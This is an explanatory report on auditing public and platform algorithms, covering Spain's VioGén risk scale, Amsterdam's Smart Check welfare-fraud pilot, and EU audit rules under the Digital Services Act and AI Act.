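The General Council of the Judiciary, which oversees Spain's judges, publishes a record of 1,000 women killed by current or former partners. Eticas took the 585 deaths from 2009 to 2019 and excluded those in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which left 475. Only 126 of these women had previously reported their partner to the police. The Government Office against Gender Violence gives a similar proportion for the whole country, with a prior report in 25.8% of the 982 killings between 2006 and 2022.

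Eticas drew two conclusions from this that do not follow. It argued that the H-scale's accuracy is misleading because the scale misses about three-quarters of homicides. But the police cannot score a woman they have never heard of, so the fault lies in the reach of police protection, not in the scale. Eticas also suggested that most of these killings are one-off events rather than the end of a history of abuse. The lack of a police report is poor evidence for that, since a survey Eticas cites found that only 21.7% of women who had suffered such violence reported it.

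Of the 126 women who had gone to the police, 55 (44%) had a protection order and 71 (56%) did not. Eticas counted the 71 as false negatives, meaning dangerous cases that VioGén had wrongly rated as low or no risk. But the record contains no VioGén scores. Judges grant protection orders, and they can refuse one to a woman with a high score or grant one to a woman with a low score. Eticas acknowledged that its data reflected judges' decisions as well as the algorithm, but it still described the missing orders as low scores in its findings.

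Actual scores became public later. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation republished by The Star, reported on a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk, which is 56%, the same as Eticas' estimate. The samples differ, so the exact match may be a coincidence, but the estimate was at least plausible.

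Neither figure is VioGén's error rate, because women whom protection saves do not appear in homicide records. Suppose 100 women would be killed without protection. The system identifies 80, and the police save 60 of those. Of the 40 who die, the system identified 20 and missed 20. An auditor who looked only at the deaths would conclude that the system misses half of all dangerous cases, when it misses a fifth. Homicide records also exclude false alarms and the much larger number of women whose partners attack them again but do not kill them.

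According to the New York Times, VioGén placed 83% of active cases in its lowest two levels. If its scores were unrelated to danger, roughly 83% of the killed women in the review should have been in those levels too, but only 56% were. The comparison is rough because the deaths and the active cases come from different years. It suggests that the scores help distinguish more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, although over half of the women in the review still had low scores.

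Eticas also compared groups of killed women who had reported violence. Of the 100 with children, 48 had a protection order, compared with 6 of the 21 without. Eticas concluded that women without children "were systematically assigned lower risk scores". The gap is 19 percentage points, but the formula from the loan example gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 41 points, so chance could explain it. It was also the largest gap in five comparisons. Women with underage children had orders about as often as women without them (44% against 45%). Even if the gap is real, it might come from judges being more willing to protect mothers. It is reasonable to ask the ministry about the gap, but it isn't evidence that the score is biased.

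### What the interviews can show

An interviewer with expertise in gender violence spoke by phone to 31 women who had been through VioGén between 2019 and 2021. All had filed their reports in Andalusia, Valencia, Madrid or Galicia. Eticas also surveyed seven lawyers and interviewed two representatives of the foundation.

More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it soon after an attack, while still in shock. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Others found the questions ambiguous or did not know what the answers were for. One thought the risk score set the distance for a restraining order. Of the women, 48% judged their experience of the system negatively, 32% had mixed views and 19% were positive. All seven lawyers had little trust in the system.

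According to the report, 35% of the women had not been told their risk level. Eticas' own web summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, reverses this, stating that only 35% had been told. Anyone citing the audit should use the full report.

Eticas found the women through Ana Bella's network, which could skew the answers in either direction. Women may be more likely to join a survivors' network if the police failed them. But members have support and may know their rights better than most, so more isolated women could have had worse experiences. Women who withdrew their complaints or returned to their partners may also be missing from the sample. Even a random sample of 31 would leave a margin of error of about 18 points either side of the 48%. Eticas states that its results cannot be generalised. It also writes that the problems led to poor or biased inputs "in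 80% of the cases", but a woman can find a question confusing and still answer it correctly.

The interviews are stronger evidence that certain problems exist. One migrant woman said police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in another city accepted it, and VioGén then rated her high risk. Auditors could not have found the first visit by analysing stored scores, because it produced no score.

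### What researchers with official data found

Most of the research that used VioGén's own data comes from people who helped develop it. For an earlier version of the form, they took 3,907 women who had reported violence in late 2015 and followed them until April 2016. They built the model on 60% of the cases and checked it on the other 40%. This design is much better for measuring errors than a list of deaths, because it includes women who came to no further harm.

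The H-scale's developers reported that it flagged 84% of the women who were later killed (its sensitivity) and did not flag 60% of the women who were not killed (its specificity). They also reported that 19% of the flagged women had been killed, which implies that about one woman in ten in their sample was a homicide victim.

Homicide is far rarer among women who go to the police. Eticas cites 70,723 police reports and 21 killings in the first half of 2021, or about 3 killings per 10,000 reports. At that rate, a scale with the same accuracy would flag about 40% of women who report violence, and only about one in 1,600 of those flagged would be killed. The scale can still help the police set priorities.

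Ministry figures quoted by the New York Times, which cover repeat violence of all kinds, show that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The levels are in the right order, but a one-in-twelve chance of further violence is hard to call negligible, and the true rates are probably higher because many women do not report a second attack.

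*Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) also used VioGén data. It proposed a method that, according to Eticas' summary, seemed to outperform the existing system, whether used alone or combined with it. One of its authors, J. L. González-Álvarez, also worked on the developers' studies. These researchers had better evidence than Eticas because they had access to the data, but outsiders could not check that evidence.

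### The ministry's answer

Two weeks after Eticas published the audit, a member of parliament asked about it in a committee of Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados. José Antonio Rodríguez González, the official responsible for VioGén, replied that the ministry's own specialists audited the system continuously and that universities and research centres also took part. He questioned the value of a sample of 31 but accepted that a larger one might give similar results. His objection is fair for the interviews, but he did not address the homicide analysis. He also promised "total transparency" to some of the people who had asked to examine the system.

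The ministry was less open when Eticas made a formal request for information that November. Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a ruling by Spain's transparency authority, records that the ministry refused to release anonymised data, saying this might identify victims and harm police work. The ministry had never carried out a data protection impact assessment, which it considered unnecessary for a system dating from 2007. It described VioGén as a "mere algorithm" with no AI, and called Eticas' work a "supposed" audit whose reliability it could not assess.

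The authority ordered the ministry to hand over VioGén's technical specification within ten working days. It rejected the requests for audit reports and an impact assessment because the ministry had said they did not exist. Eticas had not appealed against the refusal to release the data, so the authority did not rule on it.

### VioGén 2

The ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in October 2024, and new police rules for using it took effect in July 2025, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics* (2025). An official quoted in the same source said that new indicators and better calibration reduced the risk of error. StopVAW's *Spain* (2025), a short news summary, reports that the new version no longer classifies any woman as "no risk" and requires more detailed information from the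 police.

Spain removed the "unappreciated" level, which Eticas had criticised, in VioGén 2, but there is no good evidence that the audit or the later press coverage caused the overhaul. Spain in English (2025) reported that the ministry called the changes a scheduled update, and Rodríguez González was already describing the move to VioGén 2 in March 2022. The audit and press coverage may have influenced the details. Removing the level will make little difference if the same women now count as "low risk" and receive the same protection.

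The Spanish Ministry of the Interior has since convened a committee to analyse the circumstances of each murder. This may reveal mistakes in individual cases, but a review of deaths alone cannot measure VioGén 2's error rate any better than Eticas could measure its predecessor's. To test the claim of better calibration, researchers, preferably ones who did not build the system, would need to compare the new scores with later violence among all the women assessed.

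In 2025, the legal scholar Morondo Taramundi examined how VioGén fits into Spain's rules on gender violence. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) concludes that VioGén is probably a high-risk system under the AI Act, because the police use it to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. If the ministry is right that VioGén contains no AI, the Act would not apply to it.

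### Whether the audit was worth doing

VioGén would not qualify for an adversarial audit under a strict reading of Galdon Clavell's checklist, because it computes a weighted sum with fixed weights and so is not an unsupervised system. She was right to lead one anyway, because a score that is too low can leave a woman without protection from a man who then kills her.

Eticas had already tried to arrange an internal audit, and outside researchers needed the ministry's permission to see the data. A stand-alone audit was therefore the only independent check outsiders could make. It was feasible largely because a public body runs the tool. The state publishes records of the killings, members of parliament can question the officials in charge, and Eticas could demand documents under transparency law. If a private company had run a similar tool, an auditor might have had little more than the interviews.

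The audit could not establish how often VioGén is wrong. The most useful next step would be to ask the ministry for a summary table showing how many women received each score and how many of those women reported further violence within, say, six months, broken down by age, nationality and whether they had children. The ministry could leave out very small groups to protect victims' identities. The data would still come from the operator, but it would show how often VioGén is wrong without releasing any case files.

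## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, tested on live applications

Smart Check was a machine learning model that Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city tried it on real applicants in 2023, found that it flagged too many people and seemed to treat some groups worse than others, and dropped it. The trial was not an adversarial audit, because the city designed it and city employees decided which flags were right. But the model had passed the city's bias tests before launch, so the case is a good way to check Galdon Clavell's claim that some faults appear only in production.

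Outsiders know far more about Smart Check than about VioGén. Amsterdam gave several versions of the model to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which examined them with two partners. The findings came out in June 2025 in Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) and in an MIT Technology Review article, also published as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

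### The model and its safeguards

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the first check and flag fewer people, more accurately. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money.

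The model was an "explainable boosting machine", whose results are easier to trace than those of most machine learning models. It calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes further precautions, drawing largely on the city's own evaluation. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, told applicants about the model on the application form and let them opt out, though nobody did. Employees reviewing flagged applications used a checklist of six questions, so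 that they would not simply look for reasons to confirm the flag. Çapkurt, a legal scholar, is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, so she is not a complete outsider.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project. The city used fewer variables and dropped age in response to its comments, but in March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It considered an algorithm disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credited the Council, which had long since stopped taking part, with "valuable input".

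### What the first bias test found

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. In 2022 it ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few operators do before launch. Caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

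Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

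Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 29% worse off. The third row, where the gap was 70%, matters more to an applicant who has done nothing wrong. Dutch applicants did worse in the last row because more of their flags were mistaken.

The city could not easily make all four rows equal across groups. The second row is the first multiplied by the fourth (for non-Dutch applicants, 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%), so if the first differs between groups, the second can be equal only if the fourth differs too. When groups differ in how often an investigation is justified, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every measure at once. But a better model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse slightly overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing one kind of bias always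 increases another.

### How reweighting works

To reduce the bias, the city used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. To illustrate a common version, suppose the training data covers 500 people with a Western nationality and 500 with a non-Western one, and investigators judged 200 of the first group and 300 of the second worth investigating. A model trained on this data can learn to suspect people with features that are common among non-Western applicants.

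The developer works out how many cases of each kind there would be if nationality and the investigators' judgement were unrelated. Half of all 1,000 people were worth investigating, so the expected number is 250 in each group. Dividing the expected number by the actual one gives the weight:

| Kind of case | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
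| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

The developer then retrains the model, counting an error on a higher-weight case one and a half times as much as an error on a lower-weight case. The weighted share of cases worth investigating is now half in each group, so features that merely track nationality are less useful for prediction. The developer needs people's nationality to set the weights, but the model does not use it to score anyone.

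Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in the same pattern. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

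The city had corrected only for nationality, though. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might also discriminate against combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background. An average for all migrants would not reveal bias against such a subgroup.

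### The pilot

In 2023 the city began using the model on incoming applications, so its flags could now affect applicants. The pilot ran from April to August according to Çapkurt, April to July according to the city's register entry, and June to August according to Lighthouse. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Employees reviewed those 408 and decided which needed a full investigation.

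The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the number rose. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse found that the model also disadvantaged applicants with children, which the city had not tested for.

| Test | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
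|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, before launch | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

Accounts differ on how the city compared the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the manual process, which made a comparison impossible. Çapkurt's description may reconcile the two. In it, employees reviewed only the applications the model had flagged and used its most important data points, so they did not give an independent second opinion on all 1,582 applications.

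This probably also explains a disagreement about the model's accuracy. According to Çapkurt, the city concluded that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. The journalists concluded that it was no better. Neither side can be sure without caseworkers' separate decisions on the same applications.

### Why the results changed

One possible reason is that the live applicants differed from the people in the training data. That data came from past investigations, so everyone in it had already been found suspicious, and more than half were labelled worth investigating. The manual process flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 will flag too many of them. Lighthouse reached the same conclusion, and the evidence for it is good.

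This mismatch explains the reversal of the bias much less well, because it already existed in the test before launch, which also used ordinary applications. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those of 2021 and early 2022, but the city would have to compare the two groups feature by feature to show that this caused the reversal.

Chance could account for a good part of the gender gap. If half the 1,582 applicants were women and half the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% higher risk for women would mean that about 110 women (13.9%) and 90 men (11.4%) were wrongly flagged. The formula from the loan example gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to 6 percentage points, which includes zero. With equal numbers of men and women, more than three-quarters of the flags would have to be wrong before the interval excluded zero. Chance is a weaker explanation for the full change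 from a 14% gap against men to a 22% gap against women, although the earlier figure was uncertain too.

A deeper problem is that the labels recorded whether an employee considered an application "investigation-worthy", not whether the applicant had committed fraud. If the Participation Council's 3% figure is right, only about 47 of the 1,582 applications were fraudulent, so at least 88% of the people flagged cannot have been fraudsters, however good the model was. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, but it admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could learn to flag that group too often, and reweighting by nationality would correct this only roughly.

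A change in how employees judged the flagged applications could explain why the same model's results changed between the two tests, which biased labels in the training data cannot. Before launch, experts re-examined old files with nothing at stake, whereas in the pilot, employees with a checklist decided real applicants' cases. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, which may be significant, but no published evidence settles whether the employees' judgement was the cause.

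The good result before launch may also have been partly an artefact of how the city tested the model. The city found a gap, reweighted the model to close it, and checked the new version on applications it had already used to test the old one, which is less convincing than a check on new applications. The reweighted model would also have flagged some people the old one had not, and if experts did not re-examine their files, the city had less reliable labels for them.

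The evidence therefore supports the view that the mix of training data caused the model to flag too many applications, and shows that at least the gender gap could be partly due to chance. The cause of the reversal is still unknown.

### What an outside auditor would have added

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports did part of an outside auditor's job. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned totals for each group. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The tests revealed the disadvantage for parents, but the arrangement still depended on the city's honesty. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results, and a few figures differed from those in its published bias report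 by more than rounding would explain, though Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation.

An auditor with a role in the pilot could have corrected its main weaknesses. The most useful change would have been for caseworkers and the model to assess the same applications separately, and for reviewers who did not know either decision to check a random sample. The sample should have included applications that neither had flagged, to show how many errors both missed. Having two reviewers check each application would also have shown how subjective the labels were.

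An auditor should also have asked beforehand how many applications the test needed. Under the assumptions above, an 80% chance of detecting the gender gap requires about 2,800 men and 2,800 women, three and a half times as many people as the pilot covered. The city could have collected that many applications without putting anyone at risk by recording the model's scores while caseworkers made the decisions as before.

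A fully external test would have been much harder, because submitting invented welfare applications could amount to fraud. Since the city had disclosed the model, the journalists could enter invented applicants into it directly. Such tests show how each feature affects the score, but not how the model treats real applicants. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment system, used five years of real decisions and notes that such evidence on public-sector AI is still limited.

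An auditor who relied on documents alone could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. The city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still contains the claims of more equal treatment and better selection that the city made before the pilot ended.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that revealed "enormous bias". In a January 2024 letter, he wrote that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule it out with certainty, and that what matters is how much bias is acceptable.

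Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, the extra time would have produced roughly enough applications to measure the gender gap. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to a manual process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

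De Zwart, one of the critics, thought instead that the city had applied every recommended safeguard to a fundamentally bad idea, and suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the result. She agreed that the manual process discriminated too, but did not see that as a reason to add an algorithm. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, argued that politicians should have decided which kinds of profiling were acceptable before the city spent years on the technical work.

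Amsterdam was right to stop using the model on real applicants, mainly because it increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce. The evidence of bias was weaker than Groot Wassink's words suggest. It was a stronger reason to run further tests, without consequences for applicants, than to abandon the work. Berkers and Chen also have a fair point about the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

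## European law on when auditors must test the system itself

Amsterdam tested its welfare model voluntarily, and Eticas could not make Spain's Interior Ministry open VioGén to an outside test. EU law now requires some companies to give auditors access. The auditors must always check whether the company complies with the law, but they have to test the system itself only in certain circumstances.

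### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Services that the EU has designated as having more than 45 million monthly users there, such as TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, must commission an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. Each service chooses and pays its auditor. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that most platforms chose a Big Four accounting firm for the first round of reports, which came out at the end of 2024. Ernst & Young (EY) audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting.

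The auditor works through a long list of obligations. Three of them depend on what an algorithm does to users:

- Users must be able to change how the platform recommends content to them, and at least one option must not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.
- The platform must not show profiled advertisements to anyone it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor.
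- Nobody may target advertisements on the platform by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health, political opinions or sexual orientation.

The platform must give its auditor access to data, documents, staff, premises, computer systems and test environments, which is far more than Eticas had when it audited VioGén. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues note in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (2025) that DSA auditors can test a platform's algorithms much as outside researchers do.

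### When a test becomes compulsory

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Before starting work, the auditor estimates three risks for each obligation. Inherent risk is the risk of a breach arising from the nature of the service, how people use it and the obligation itself. Control risk is the risk that the platform's own checks fail to prevent or correct a misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a relevant misstatement.

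A misstatement includes any omission or error, deliberate or accidental, in what the platform reports or in the test environment it provides. For example, it would be a misstatement if TikTok sincerely but wrongly declared that it does not profile minors for advertising. For an AI system, detection risk is therefore in practice the chance that the audit misses an existing fault.

For the advertising ban, inherent risk is high on a platform that has many teenage users and personalises almost everything. Control risk depends on how well the platform's staff and software catch profiled advertisements before minors see them. Detection risk depends on the auditor's methods and is the only one of the three that the auditor can reduce directly. Auditors often multiply the three to calculate audit risk, the chance of a wrong conclusion.

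The auditor must reduce this risk enough to give its conclusion with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute, without giving a percentage. An auditor that cannot reach that level must explain why.

Article 10 sets out the minimum work:

| What the auditor must do | When |
|---|---|
| Analyse and test the platform's internal controls | Always |
| Analyse whether the platform complies with each obligation, including through its algorithms | Always |
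| Test whether the platform complies, including by testing its algorithms | If the auditor has "reasonable doubts" or considers a test necessary |

To test a control on advertising to minors, an auditor might pick 30 changes to the advertising software and check that a manager approved each one. To analyse compliance, it might study the platform's records of which advertisements minors saw. To test compliance, it could register as a 16-year-old and see which advertisements appear. The platform could pass the first two checks even if its system is profiling minors, because a manager can approve a faulty change and the records can be wrong.

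The regulation lists three grounds for reasonable doubt:

- the auditor's own professional judgement and scepticism, including about the platform's internal controls;
- outside signs of a risk, in particular reports by the European Board for Digital Services (the national DSA regulators), Commission guidance, and audits under codes of conduct or crisis protocols;
- events during the audit, such as a crisis, that require the platform to do more to comply.

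Only the first ground depends entirely on the auditor's own view. Under the regulation, an official report that points to a risk is enough to establish the doubt, whatever the auditor thinks. The list is open-ended, and Holznagel argues that formal investigations and well-founded complaints from outsiders should also count. This is sensible, since the Commission is unlikely to open a case against a platform without some sign of a problem.

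Auditors in the first round had no report from the European Board for Digital Services to consider. The Board has now published two, and the latest, published on 1 July 2026, discusses the protection of minors (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). An auditor would now find it hard to justify having no doubts about how a large social media platform treats children, though they could still argue that a report on risks across all platforms does not show a fault in any one of them.

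### Outside tests under the AI Act

The AI Act has a separate rule for some high-risk systems. Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. The provider is the company or public body that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. The assessor examines the provider's technical documentation and may demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

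This is somewhat stricter than the DSA rule, because the assessor has to judge whether the existing tests are good enough. The assessor can also get full access to the training and test data where relevant, and to the model's parameters once other ways of checking have failed. But an assessor who is easily satisfied never has to test anything, and the provider chooses the assessor. The main assessment also takes place before launch, so it cannot detect faults that appear only in real use. The assessor may run further tests during later periodic audits but does not have to.

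Annex VII covers few systems. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems may need a notified body. These include remote facial recognition, emotion recognition and software that sorts people by sensitive traits. Their providers can choose to assess themselves if they fully apply the official technical standards. For the other listed uses, including policing and welfare, providers assess their own systems, so a new VioGén or Smart Check would not need an outside test even if it counted as high-risk AI. AI in products such as medical devices goes through that product's approval procedure, which may involve a notified body and parts of Annex VII.

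None of these high-risk rules applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, partly because the technical standards and the national assessment bodies were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to conduct and document adversarial tests, whether or not an assessor thinks they are needed. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models. The tests are adversarial in the computer security sense. The provider can run them itself, and they examine the model rather than every product built on it. The rule therefore doesn't require an independent test of a chatbot that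 a bank builds on such a model to answer customers.

### What the platform auditors tested

Platform audits are the best evidence of what auditors do when the law leaves much of the testing to their judgement. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on the three obligations covering recommendations, minors and sensitive data. The reports cover August 2023 to June 2024.

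| Obligation | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to find | Checked the settings, but could not confirm that they worked throughout the period |
| No profiled advertising to minors | Reported validating how YouTube separates minors from adults, without giving a method or error rate | Accepted the age that users had stated | No finding given in the study |
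| No targeting with sensitive data | Relied on a list of permitted targeting options | Relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocked advertisements containing banned keywords |

Audits by the same accounting firm also differed. EY compared actual recommendations on YouTube but checked only the settings on Facebook and Instagram. Its Facebook and Instagram reports were almost identical, though the platforms and their users differ. For YouTube, EY did not report how much the settings changed what users saw. A setting that altered one recommendation in a hundred would have some influence but give users little control.

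A check of the settings can miss problems that an ordinary user would notice. Holznagel points out that campaigners had complained that Facebook's option without profiling did not stay selected. EY did not mention this. An auditor who selected the option and came back a day later would probably have found out whether the complaint was true.

KPMG's findings on TikTok were more favourable than the study suggests. The study quotes KPMG as saying that it could not get enough evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* quotes another part of the same audit, in which KPMG determined that the settings "did appropriately alter the performance" of those systems. Both statements can be true if the settings worked when KPMG checked them but KPMG could not vouch for the rest of the year.

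On advertising to minors, EY accepted Meta's view that a user's stated age gave "reasonable certainty". Meta also showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors, so EY did not have to decide what counted as profiling. This policy is cautious, but it does not protect a 14-year-old who claims to be 19. Commission guidelines from July 2025 no longer treat a stated age as sufficient on its own, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The guidelines are not binding, though, and cover the wider duty to protect minors.

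None of the auditors' checks on sensitive data would reliably detect a proxy for that data. An advertiser who cannot target people with diabetes might still be able to target people who watch videos about sugar-free cooking. To find out whether this happens, an auditor would have to examine who receives the advertisements. Blocking keywords is useful, but it only checks the words in an advertisement.

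Solarova and her co-authors observe that KPMG reached negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY reached positive ones with little published support. Four reports by two firms are too few to show a pattern. Still, if candid auditors reach more negative conclusions, platforms have a reason to hire less candid ones. The study has two other limits. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so EY may have described its age validation in a confidential annex. They also develop the kind of simulated-user tests they recommend.

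### What changed in the second year

Results improved in 2025. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, covers 23 services in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) and reports that the share of negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%. Nineteen of the services still got a negative overall opinion, but under the Commission's rules a single negative conclusion is enough to cause that.

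No auditor gave a negative conclusion on recommender systems in 2025, but these conclusions cover only whether platforms explain how they recommend content and let users change it. Harm from the recommendations falls under a separate duty to assess and reduce risks, and auditors gave no conclusion on that duty for several social media platforms.

KPMG reports that auditors of recommender systems always did at least some "substantive" testing, because no platform's internal controls were good enough to rely on alone. However, substantive testing can mean inspecting records or code as well as observing what users see, and many reports did not clearly state which methods the auditors used. The second-year audit published by X (2025) describes its purpose as evaluating the company's "systems and processes", which suggests that controls were still central.

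### Why auditors held back

The auditors gave three main reasons for limiting their work. One was that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission might hold evidence that contradicted EY's. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's, including the duties to assess risks and protect minors.

Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip an obligation because of an open investigation, and EY acknowledged that Meta had cooperated fully. The auditors have a partial defence, since the Commission's rules let them explain why they could not reach reasonable assurance, but they should still try to reach it. An open investigation is a reason to test more, and an auditor can report what it found without predicting what the Commission will decide.

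FTI Consulting examined X's risk assessments despite an open investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence that X carried them out robustly. But X's *Independent Audit* (2024) leaves out obligations for which there was too little evidence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also notes that FTI cut back planned tests of X's recommender system because the experts it needed were unavailable.

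The auditors also did not want to interpret the law. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal opinions, and EY said in its assurance report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The DSA contains many vague terms, and the Commission's rules tell auditors to base their criteria partly on information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. But the same rules allow an auditor to criticise those benchmarks and still reach a positive conclusion, so their drafters clearly expected auditors to question them. If Meta decides what "reasonable certainty" means and EY checks only whether Meta meets its own definition, the audit cannot show whether Meta complies with the law.

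The last reason was the nature of algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY warned that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, and it gave no assurance on their design, operation or monitoring. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag and argues that auditors should test algorithms precisely because they may not work as intended. He is right about that, but the disclaimer is probably also meant to limit EY's liability. EY did inspect some of YouTube's code and recommendations, so its work went further than the disclaimer suggests.

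### An independent test of TikTok

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's advertising to minors without the company's help. They created pairs of sock puppet accounts with the same gender and interest, one for a user aged 16 or 17 and the other for a user aged 20 or 21. The accounts connected through Germany in December 2025 and used TikTok's website.

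The researchers first spent a day making each account look interested in beauty, fitness or gaming. A program searched for videos on the topic, watched them to the end, liked them and saved them. Over the next ten days, each account was active on TikTok for an hour a day, engaging with videos on its topic and skipping the rest. Both accounts in a pair ran at the same time. The researchers also tried a pair for politics, but dropped it because their software could not classify the videos reliably.

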